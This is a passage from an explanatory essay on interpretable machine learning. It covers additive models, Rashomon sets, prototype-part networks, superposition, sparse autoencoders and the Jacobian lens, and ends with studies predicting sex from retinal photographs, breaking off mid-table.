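A developer can repair such a model by setting the asthma term to zero or changing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Because each term averages zero over the training patients, setting one to zero leaves the average score unchanged. Removing asthma from the data and retraining would be less reliable, because the terms for related features, such as wheezing, could then encode part of the same pattern.

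### Breiman, Rudin and the price of simplicity

In his 2001 paper, Breiman argued that people have to choose between simplicity and accuracy because "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He called this conflict the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. His own random forests predicted better, but nobody can read the many trees in a forest as one explanation.

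Rudin replies that Breiman compared complex models with ones that were too simple. Breiman's examples of readable models were weighted sums and the trees made by CART, a program he had co-developed in 1984. CART picks its questions with rules of thumb and may miss better trees, so the B for its trees does not necessarily apply to all trees. According to Rudin, current programs can find accurate short trees in seconds or minutes, even for large data sets.

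Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, objected to Breiman's paper when it came out. Rudin recounts that Hoadley's models with 27 to 36 characteristics all did equally well on test cases, and that adjusting for interactions did not help. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that Hoadley's case was an exception, but Rudin thinks such results are the norm for tables of data with noisy outcomes.

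Caruana and colleagues give figures for predicting two medical outcomes, death from pneumonia and readmission to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

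These results support Rudin's point that straight lines are too simple. The additive models clearly beat logistic regression and did about as well as the opaque models or better. On the pneumonia data, the AUC of the model with pairs fell by about 0.01 when the researchers replaced continuous measurements such as age with ranges chosen by medical experts. Much of the model's advantage therefore came from the exact shape of the curves.

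The comparison includes no neural network. In the 1990s, one had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put it roughly level with the additive models. On the project's other data set, the network's lead was 0.09, and the paper does not test whether an additive model could have matched the network there.

The readmission model has 4,456 terms. At a minute each, reading them all would take about 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues instead read the six terms that contributed most to the score of each of three patients. For one high-risk patient, all six were drugs used in aggressive cancer treatment. A doctor can check such a list item by item, but nobody could hold the whole model in mind, so by Lipton's definitions it is decomposable but not simulatable. It is also far larger than the models Rudin envisages, which fit on an index card.

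Some evidence from economics comes from outside both groups. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − best possible error)

If a naive guess has an error of 100, the best possible prediction has an error of 60, and an economic model has an error of 64, then the model is 90% complete. The lowest possible error is usually unknown, so researchers often substitute the error of a flexible machine learning model.

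One readable model for how people value gambles has a single parameter, α. It predicts that someone would swap a gamble for a guaranteed payment of (Σ pᵢzᵢ^α)^(1/α), where pᵢ is the chance of winning zᵢ. With α = 0.5, a 50% chance of €100 is worth €25. Economists have since added features such as a tendency to misjudge probabilities. Liang cites several studies, including some on simple gambles and on cooperation in a repeated game, in which economic models were nearly complete, meaning that they predicted almost as well as more flexible models. With more data, the flexible models might have outperformed them. Flexible models already predict some outcomes, including people's future jobs and wages, better than classic economic models do.

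### Why noisy problems may have simple solutions

Breiman himself supplied the idea that Rudin uses against him. He noticed that many different models often predict about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set is the set of all models f in some class F, such as trees with at most three questions, whose loss L is close to the lowest in that class:

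R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_best) + ε }

The loss is the average error on the training data, and ε is a margin that the developer chooses.

Semenova and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a large Rashomon set of complex models must contain simple ones:

- *Approximation*: the simple models are part of the complex class, and every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ, measured by how much their outputs differ.
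- *Smoothness*: the loss is bounded, and two models whose outputs differ by δ have losses that differ by at most Kδ, for some fixed K.
- *Size*: the Rashomon set has room for whole balls of radius δ, where a ball is a model together with all the models within δ of it.

Each ball then contains a simple model, so a set with room for 20 separate balls contains at least 20 simple models. For instance, if the best complex model has a loss of 0.30, K is 1 and δ is 0.02, some simple model has a loss of at most 0.32. The simple models will also do about as well on new cases if there are enough training cases and the simple class is not flexible enough to overfit.

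The argument depends heavily on the approximation condition. If short formulas can closely imitate long ones, it is hardly surprising that some short formulas are good. In the blood test with 2,500 weak signals, no formula with ten measurements comes close to the full sum, so there could be many good long formulas and no good short one. Semenova and colleagues accept that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. They suggest running several different kinds of algorithm and looking for a readable model if all of them perform about equally well. In their experiments, the algorithms tended to perform similarly when the Rashomon set was large, and accurate sparse models existed in the same cases. Similar scores are therefore a good reason to look for a readable model, but they don't guarantee finding one.

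Rudin's 2025 essay also explains why the set should be large when outcomes are noisy. Noise makes the measured losses vary more, so models do worse on new cases than in training. Developers respond by choosing a simpler class of models, and a larger share of that class is about equally good. This reasoning holds only if there is enough noise, developers do respond this way, and simple functions can approximate complex ones.

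Noise can hide a simple model's mistakes. Suppose the best possible rule is wrong 30% of the time because chance affects the outcome. A simpler model gives the opposite answer to the rule in 5% of cases, and the rule is wrong in 30% of those cases too. The simpler model's error is 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.32, only 2 percentage points worse than the rule's. Without the noise, it would be 5 points worse. If the Rashomon set includes every model within 2 points of the best, the simpler model belongs to it only because of the noise.

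If coin tosses decided the labels, every model would do equally well on new cases, including one that always answers "yes". So the lack of a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy may just mean that the measurements contain little information. How noisy a problem is also depends on what people record. The pneumonia data include "lung infiltrate" as a yes-or-no entry, which omits nearly everything else in the X-ray. A network given the image itself might predict some of what looks like chance in the recorded data.

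### Images, text and prototype parts

Rudin does not claim that short trees can replace networks for photographs or language. She calls these problems non-noisy because the input determines the answer, as when a photograph shows a chair, so she expects the Rashomon effect to be weaker for them. This explanation fits photographs better than text. The earlier words in a sentence rarely determine the next one, so predicting it is noisy by her definition, yet neural networks dominate that task too.

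A better explanation may be that each input means little on its own. An additive model would have a curve for each pixel, but moving a chair slightly to the left changes which pixels are dark. A sum of separate curves is unlikely to represent "chair" well, so the approximation condition fails whether or not the labels are noisy. Even if such a model did work, people would learn nothing about chairs from the curve for one pixel's brightness.

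Prototype-part networks are a compromise that uses an ordinary neural network to compute learned features, then makes the final decision in a form that people can inspect. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for the best-known design, ProtoPNet. The network divides an image into a grid and computes a list of learned features for each position. It compares every position with a set of stored prototypes, which people can view as patches of training images, and records the best match for each prototype. The score for a class is a weighted sum of those matches. For example, the network might assign a bird to a certain species mainly because its head closely resembles the head in a training photograph.

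The original ProtoPNet had 2,000 prototypes, 10 for each of 200 bird species. A person can see which image patches it treats as similar, but not whether they are similar in colour, shape or some texture that people don't notice. The learned features it uses to compare patches are as opaque as those in any other network.

People can also correct these models. Donnelly and colleagues kept the learned features and prototypes fixed, so that only the final weights w could vary. Near the best weights w*, the loss is approximately

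L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*)

where H measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. The weights with a loss below a chosen limit fill an ellipse if there are two weights, and its higher-dimensional equivalent if there are more. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which amounts to taking a slice through this shape. If the slice misses the shape, the software reports that no good model of this form can do without the prototype.

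To test this, the researchers put coloured squares on the training photographs of 100 bird species and trained a network that came to rely on them. They then asked 31 people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused on a square. The participants removed 81 prototypes on average and took about 34 minutes. Accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point. The computation took 2.1 minutes, compared with 94 for an earlier method. This was an easy case, because anyone can recognise a coloured square in a photograph of a bird.

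In a second test, on a model that sorts skin lesions into seven categories, the researchers reduced the number of prototypes from 21 to 12, and accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. They also wanted to remove another prototype that seemed to focus on the wrong thing, but the software reported that it was necessary. When they removed it anyway, accuracy dropped to 57.9%. This drop doesn't show that the prototype is medically sound, because accuracy would also fall if the prototype relied on something irrelevant in the photographs that predicts the label throughout the collection. Both tests compare ways of editing a prototype model, so they don't measure how much accuracy people lose by choosing such a model over an ordinary network.

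### Equally good models that tell different stories

If a Rashomon set contains one good readable model, it probably contains many. Iin (2025), in *VAR*, presents software for comparing such models and demonstrates it on 152 decision trees from a single set. One tree might refuse a loan because of income and another because of a short credit history, with almost the same accuracy overall. Each tree is an exact account of its own calculation, but the data do not show which tree describes how borrowers behave.

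The models can also disagree about individuals. Two models that are each wrong 20% of the time can give different answers in up to 40% of cases, if they are never wrong about the same case. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on sets of good models and describes conflicts in both predictions and attribution scores. Advice to applicants based on one model often fails under another. Someone who follows such advice on how to get a loan may still be refused if the bank has since switched models.

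Breiman raised this difficulty against statisticians who inferred how nature works from a single fitted formula, and Rudin agrees with him on that point. To learn about the world, she prefers to measure a feature's importance across many good models, each fitted to a slightly different resampling of the data. A feature that matters in nearly all of them is more likely to have a real influence than one that appears in only a single tree.

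Rudin and her colleagues see the variety of models as an advantage for making decisions, because experts can choose the one that best fits what they know. This works well when the experts know something that is not in the data. If they only have expectations, they may reject a correct model because it surprises them. A bank could also pick whichever model gives the most presentable reasons. In the pneumonia project, the doctors had good grounds for rejecting the asthma rule because they knew how hospitals treated asthmatics. Accuracy on the hospitals' records would have given them no reason to remove it.

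## Finding and naming the features inside a neural network

For images and language, developers usually keep the neural network, so researchers try to find out which properties of the input it computes to reach an answer. If they could name these learned features, they could explain a prediction in terms of fur or sarcasm instead of pixels and letters.

The obvious place to look for features is the network's units. Each unit computes one number, and the numbers that all the units in a layer produce for an input are the layer's activity. In the spam example, the learned feature h, for "free" and "winner" together, had its own unit. A trained network rarely has a separate unit for each feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some units in image networks respond to one clear thing, such as a curve, but that this seems rare in large language models.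 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, pieces of programming code and proper names. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, and an engineer learns very little from knowing that it is active.

### Five features in two units

A likely cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Each feature is represented by a direction, meaning a particular combination of activity across the units, rather than by a single unit. With two units, the activity is a point on a flat sheet and each feature is an arrow on it. Only two arrows can be at right angles, so any further features must overlap with others.

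Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features into two units and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, as directions at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

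In the pentagon, the network reads a feature by measuring how far the activity extends along that feature's arrow. It then subtracts a constant, here 0.31, and replaces negative results with 0.

| Active features | Reading of 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1, raw | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Only 1, corrected | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3, raw | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
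| 1 and 3, corrected | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network correctly detects a feature that is active alone. But if features 1 and 3 are active together, it misses both and detects feature 2, which is absent. Such errors are rare if the features are rarely active. If each feature is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, 80% of the inputs with any active feature have only one. That share rises to 98% if each is active 1% of the time.

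The top row also shows why the units are hard to read. If arrow 1 points along the first unit, that row gives the unit's response to each of the five features, which is positive for three and negative for two.

Large networks have room for many more features. Each layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, passes on 2,304 numbers. Two random directions in that space are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Suppose the layer stores 73,728 features in random directions, each with a strength of 1 when active, and a feature counts as detected when the reading along its direction is above 0.5. With 20 features active, their overlaps add an error of about 0.09 to each reading, and false detections are extremely rare. With 160 active, the error is about 0.26, and some 2,100 absent features would be falsely detected.

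*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a polysemantic network as a compressed version of a larger one in which every unit represents a single concept. But Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results from toy models apply to real networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) adds that superposition may explain only some polysemantic units.

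### Probes and concept vectors

If features are directions, a researcher with a concept in mind can search for its direction. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activity instead of on the original input. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks for probes. For one task, they gave a language model the names of athletes, recorded its activity at the last token (a word or piece of a word), and trained probes to tell from that activity whether the athlete played basketball. If a probe computes a weighted sum of the activity, its weights form a direction.

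Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018 to test whether the direction a probe finds affects the network's output. A researcher trains a probe to separate the network's activations for striped pictures from those for random ones, then checks whether moving the activations slightly towards "striped" raises the network's score for "zebra". If it does for most photographs of zebras, the network's zebra score is sensitive to stripes.

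This extra step is needed because a successful probe shows only that information is present, as Glocker and colleagues noted for race in X-ray networks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by the researchers' company, Anthropic. The researchers gave the model short passages whose language the text never named. For a Spanish passage, they could read "Spanish" from the model's activity whatever the task was. When they replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they made the same replacement and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Only the question about authors depended on the direction for "Spanish",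 though it was present in both tasks.

### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody can train a probe for a concept that nobody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for many directions at once, without labels. It rewrites the activity of the first network as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. If a is the activity, it computes

z = max(0, W_enc a + b_enc)

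â = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The encoder, in the first line, gives each dictionary entry a strength zⱼ, and most of these strengths should be 0. The decoder, in the second line, multiplies each direction dⱼ by its strength and adds up the results to get â, a reconstruction of the activity. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activity has numbers. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 8,192 entries to represent 768 numbers from an image network.

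Training adjusts the directions and the encoder to minimise

loss = Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first sum is the reconstruction error. The second is the lasso penalty, weighted by λ. The pentagon shows why the penalty is necessary. Feature 1 alone produces the activity 1 × d₁, which also equals 1.62 × d₂ + 1.62 × d₅. Both descriptions are exact, so both have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is λ for the correct one and 3.24λ for the other.

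The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate every feature somewhat, because the loss for a feature like feature 1 is lowest at a strength of 1 − λ/2. Many newer designs drop the penalty and instead keep the k largest strengths, setting the rest to 0.

The method works only if the sparsest description uses the same features as the network, which need not be true. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions for "red" and "round", and the two properties always occur together in the training data. The sparsity penalty is 2λ for two entries of strength 1, but only 1.41λ for a single "red and round" entry. Training will then favour the combined entry, even if later layers use the two properties separately.

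### Labelling a feature and changing it

The entries in a trained dictionary have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. In a small language model, this produced names such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers", according to *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), a paper that defends the method. In a larger model, one entry responded to mentions of the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish.

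There are too many entries for people to label, so language models usually label them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues gave a language model up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activated an entry and asked for a short description. They then gave a second copy of the model only that description and 100 new passages, half of which activated the entry, and asked it to guess which ones did. They scored the description by the share of correct guesses.

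The 50 positive passages activate the entry to varying degrees, which makes this test stricter than one that uses only the strongest examples. But the entry is active in half of the test passages, a far higher share than in ordinary text. Suppose guesses based on a label are right for 90% of the active passages and 90% of the inactive ones, and the entry is active in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary passages. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, guesses based on the label would correctly identify 90 as active and wrongly identify 9,990. A label can therefore score 0.90 and still be much too broad.

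To test what a feature does, researchers change its strength and see how the network's output changes. Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that brought up the bridge in every answer. This shows what the feature does when its strength is raised far above its usual level, which may differ from what it normally does. A more demanding test is whether researchers can change one fact without changing related ones. For example, they copy some of the feature strengths from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

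### From features to steps

Circuit tracing connects features into a sequence of steps for a particular prompt. It often uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but use the activity in one layer to construct the output of a later one. An earlier feature's contribution to a later one is then roughly the earlier feature's strength on that prompt multiplied by the weight between them.

In an example with invented numbers, a model is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A feature for webs has a strength of 2.0 and a weight of 0.6 to a feature for spiders, so it adds 1.2 to the spider feature. A feature for animals adds 0.3, which brings the spider feature's strength to 1.5. The spider feature has a weight of 0.8 to the score for "8", so it adds 1.2 to that score. Researchers calculate thousands of such products, keep the largest and draw them as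 a diagram. They check the diagram by suppressing the spider feature and seeing whether the score for "8" falls.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied this approach to the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *J-Space* (2026), a sceptical article on later work, they traced hidden multi-step reasoning, rhyme planning and circuits shared between languages. Such a diagram covers one prompt and describes the transcoders' imitation of the network. It does not label anything the transcoders fail to reproduce.

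### Turning features into hypotheses

Features can also describe a pattern in data, not just a network. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, present a method called HypotheSAEs, which looks for statements about what predicts an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline:

1. A language model turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites these lists with a dictionary.
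2. A lasso regression selects the entries that best predict the outcome.
3. A language model labels each selected entry from texts that do and do not excite it. The label, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked", is a hypothesis that people can test on other texts.

The label may predict worse than the entry it describes, and Movva and colleagues proved a limit on the loss. Let the outcome range from 0 to 1, and let S be the difference between its average in texts with and without some property. Then

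S(label) ≥ S(entry) − δ

δ = (1 − m) / q

Here m is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the entry, or the share of texts activating the entry that fit the label, whichever is lower. The value q is the share of texts that don't fit the label or the share that don't activate the entry, whichever is lower. If the entry's S is 0.20 and m and q are both 0.95, the label's S is at least about 0.15. If m is 0.80 instead, δ is 0.21, which is larger than the entry's S, so the labels have to be very accurate for the guarantee to be useful.

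Movva and colleagues tried the method on headlines, speeches in the US Congress and restaurant reviews. It produced 60 hypotheses, of which 45 were statistically significant, compared with at most 24 for any of three other methods. If all 60 had been false, about three would have passed a test at the 5% level by chance. Some of the hypotheses are unsurprising, such as that Republicans talk more about illegal immigration, but others are less obvious, such as that headlines get less engagement when they ask the reader a question.

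These are correlations, and they can depend on other variables. For example, questions might reduce clicks on political headlines and increase them on health headlines, and the two effects could cancel out in the full data. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can account for a variable such as topic when they select entries. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines such hypotheses with formal statistical testing, and *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses dictionary entries to describe how chatbots' answers differ.

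### Reading words from the middle of a model

Gurnee and colleagues avoid the labelling step by starting from words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a layer's activity would affect what the model writes, now or later in the text. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts, which gives a matrix J for each layer. Leaving out a normalisation step, the scores for all the words in the model's vocabulary are

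scores = W J h

where h is the layer's activity and W is the matrix that the model already uses to turn its final activity into scores for the next word. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point.

For the prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, the same kind of swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in that order, each in a later layer than the one before.

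A model can also use one direction for several purposes. The same swap of France for China changed which capital, language and continent the model named. In 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the model ranked the expected answer first 76 times, and 101 times when the swap was made at double strength. Number swaps often failed, possibly because the model handles small numbers in a form that the lens does not capture.

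The word directions account for at most 10% of the variance in a layer's activity. To test how much they affect the model's answers, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for each unstated step without using the lens, by averaging the activity over prompts that imply the step. They then split each direction into a part made up of word directions, which held roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. When they also kept the activity along the word directions from changing in response, swapping the remainder changed the answer in 6%.

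But much of what the model computes does not appear as words in the lens. When the model continued a text with line breaks at about the right width, the lens showed no numbers, and changing every number in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the breaks. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the same change turned the answer from 46 into 65. So a person reading the lens while the model was breaking lines would have found no name for the width it was using.

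The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. Outsiders can try it on open models, but Anthropic ran most of the published tests itself, on its own models. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from experts the company invited. One of these, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), was based on a draft that was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Such comments are useful as a review but cannot replace independent replication of the experiments.

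### Simple methods that do as well

The strongest evidence against sparse autoencoders comes from comparisons with simpler tools. Kantamneni and colleagues trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on a model's activity for each of their 113 tasks, then added classifiers trained on the autoencoders' features. For each task, they picked the classifier that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. They picked an autoencoder-based classifier for 14 tasks, and adding these classifiers slightly lowered the average AUC. The autoencoders didn't help with scarce examples, rare classes or wrong labels either.

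They also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One entry detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French. It did not respond to the French phrase at all. A label such as "mentions of living rooms" does not show this limitation, because the examples behind it were in English. Another entry detected Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

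Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2025 with 500 concepts. Simple classifiers detected the concepts better than sparse autoencoders did, and asking a model in the prompt to mention a concept worked better than strengthening the matching autoencoder feature. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

Peng and colleagues, who include the developers of HypotheSAEs, reply that these comparisons all start from a known concept. Someone who wants to detect basketball players can train a classifier to do it. A dictionary is more useful to someone who doesn't know which concept to look for, because it supplies a list of candidates.

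The reply is reasonable, but simpler methods can sometimes make discoveries too. In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a dictionary entry that was good at telling the two apart responded mainly to punctuation. This worked as a shortcut because ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary classifier, run over a large collection of other text, also responded most strongly to punctuation and would have led them to the same shortcut. They accept, however, that a classifier reveals only one broad direction, while a dictionary can separate several.

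The dictionary had a clearer advantage in another case. An entry that responded to ungrammatical sentences conflicted with many labels in a well-known test set. A majority vote of three language models marked about 25% of the labels as wrong. On the sentences with wrong labels, this single entry was more accurate than an ordinary classifier trained on the faulty labels.

### Dictionaries with random parts

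Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on synthetic data whose features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, combined about 20 at a time, and trained four autoencoder designs on the results, each with exactly 3,200 entries. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

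They argue that real networks would be harder, because their features are correlated. But 20 active features in the invented data's 100 dimensions overlap more than 160 do in 2,304, so a real network may be easier in this respect. The experiment does show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activity well even when most of its directions are wrong.

An experiment on Gemma 2 2B compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that kept some parts random. In one version, the directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, training could change the directions, but their cosine similarity to the starting values had to stay at or above 0.8. The figures below come from two autoencoder designs and several levels of sparsity.

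| Test | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Directions fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Score of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.88 | – |
| Detecting a concept with one entry | 0.70 | – | 0.70 |
| Changing one fact but not others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 |

The entries in the middle column can still learn a great deal, so their results are less damaging than they look. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can have a cosine of 0.6 with almost any direction that training moves it towards, compared with about 0.02 by chance. With fixed directions, the autoencoder did clearly worse at reconstruction and at changing facts, but it scored equally well at detecting a concept, which is more worrying. With 73,728 entries to choose from, one is likely to match a concept by luck, like the best of the 1,000 worthless models.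 Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on the method.

Thomas Heap and colleagues had raised a related doubt in the 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Randomly initialized transformers are language models that have not been trained. They still tend to produce similar activity whenever the same word occurs, so a dictionary could contain a readable entry for that word. A readable entry may therefore reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned.

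The tests are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the standard collection of them. Two of its measures could get worse the longer an autoencoder trained, and he advises against using them. When he trained four similar designs three times each from different random starts, a different design scored best each time on several measures. Even the most reliable measure, which used the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, had difficulty separating similar designs. For automatic labels, Chanin estimates that differences below 0.016 can be noise, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.88 in the table is barely meaningful.

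Repeating the training can also change the dictionary, much as Burrell's digit network ended up with different weights in each run. The full title of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes the claim that "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility". If two equally good dictionaries divide the activity differently, an entry found in only one of them is weak evidence about how the model works.

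Even a good dictionary leaves part of the activity unexplained. One that explains 85% of the variance misses the other 15%, which could still be important. In the experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, a part with about 15% of a direction's variance had most of the effect on the answer.

### Too many names to read

A dictionary with 73,728 entries covers one layer of Gemma 2 2B. At ten seconds per label, reading all its labels would take eight and a half days without a break, and reading a dictionary for each of the 26 layers would take more than seven months. Together, the dictionaries would have about 8.8 billion weights, several times as many as the model. Reading only the labels of entries active on a single token, at 160 per layer, would still take over eleven hours for all 26 layers.

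Circuit tracing and the lasso shorten the list of features by keeping those that matter most for one prompt or outcome. But if a prediction depends on thousands of small contributions, as in the blood test, naming every feature only describes those contributions as concepts instead of pixels, and there are still just as many to add up.

Some entries may also have no name. Elhage and colleagues deliberately avoid defining features as things that people understand. Like Buckner, they mention protein folding, where a network might use a chemical structure that nobody recognises at first. Similarly, a dictionary could have an entry for the faint brightness shift in the hypothetical chest X-rays. An engineer could change the feature's strength and measure the effect on the diagnosis, but the images that activated it most would look like any others to a radiologist.

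## Teaching people to see what the model found

Radiologists might be able to learn to see a brightness shift that they cannot see today. To find out, researchers can tell people what a model seems to have detected, then ask them to sort new cases without the model's help. This test is stricter than naming a feature, because people pass it only if they can perceive the pattern. One well-documented attempt used photographs of the retina.

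### Men's and women's retinas

A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye. Its main landmarks are the optic disc (a bright oval where the nerve leaves the eye), the fovea (a dark spot that gives the sharpest vision) and the blood vessels that branch out from the disc. Eye doctors study these photographs every day but did not know that a patient's sex could be predicted from them. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, 2017). The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97, both for 12,026 held-out British patients and for 999 patients of American clinics.

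Other groups have since confirmed that the signal exists. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reported an AUC of 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. On photographs from another eye hospital, their network was right 85% of the time when the fovea was healthy and 69% when it was diseased, which suggests that the fovea provides part of the signal.

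Poplin and colleagues also made heat maps, and those for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc. But they made the maps with smaller, separately trained networks, so the maps did not describe the networks that had reached 0.97. Doctors could only guess what those networks were using. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) lists suggestions from the team's colleagues, which ranged from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara.

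Dieck and colleagues used their own network to test one of these ideas, that a network can recognise a woman's retina because it is a mosaic of two kinds of cell. The mosaic arises because each cell in a woman's body normally uses only one of her two X chromosomes. Women with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and therefore no mosaic. If the network relied on the mosaic, it should have classified these women as men, but it classified 33 of their 36 photographs as female, so the researchers dropped the idea.

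They then covered parts of the photographs to see which areas mattered, looked through hundreds of images, and noticed that the angle between certain blood vessels differed between the sexes. They taught this in an online quiz with a tutorial, 50 practice photographs and 50 test photographs. The 210 people who finished it were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 82.9% for the network.

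Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues at Kagoshima University had instead started with about 40 measurements that eye doctors already understood, such as vessel angles, the shape of the optic disc and the colours around it. A 2023 follow-up by Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, reports that a weighted sum of these measurements predicted sex with an AUC of 0.779 in 112 young adults. A later study, *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, gives 80.4% for this kind of regression.

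In the follow-up, which measured 109 schoolchildren every year, the AUC rose from 0.56 at the age of eight and a half to 0.73 three years later. Even then, only five of the 54 measurements differed significantly between boys and girls, and about three would do so by chance. Yamashita and colleagues conclude that the network's accuracy probably comes from many small differences that have to be judged together. If so, no short lesson could teach people everything the network detects.

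### Fourteen hypotheses and two tests

*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to learn the differences between male and female retinas from a network instead of a textbook. The researchers trained a network on 3,306 retinal photographs and examined heat maps of its decisions. They also used software that alters a photograph to raise the network's output for "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper.

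The researchers used these pictures to form 14 hypotheses about features they could measure, such as the number of vessel branches. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, then tested nine of them on another 400. Five passed again after a correction for the number of tests. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations.

| Men's eyes compared with women's | First test | Second test |
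|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| More branching points | 0.98 | 0.30 |
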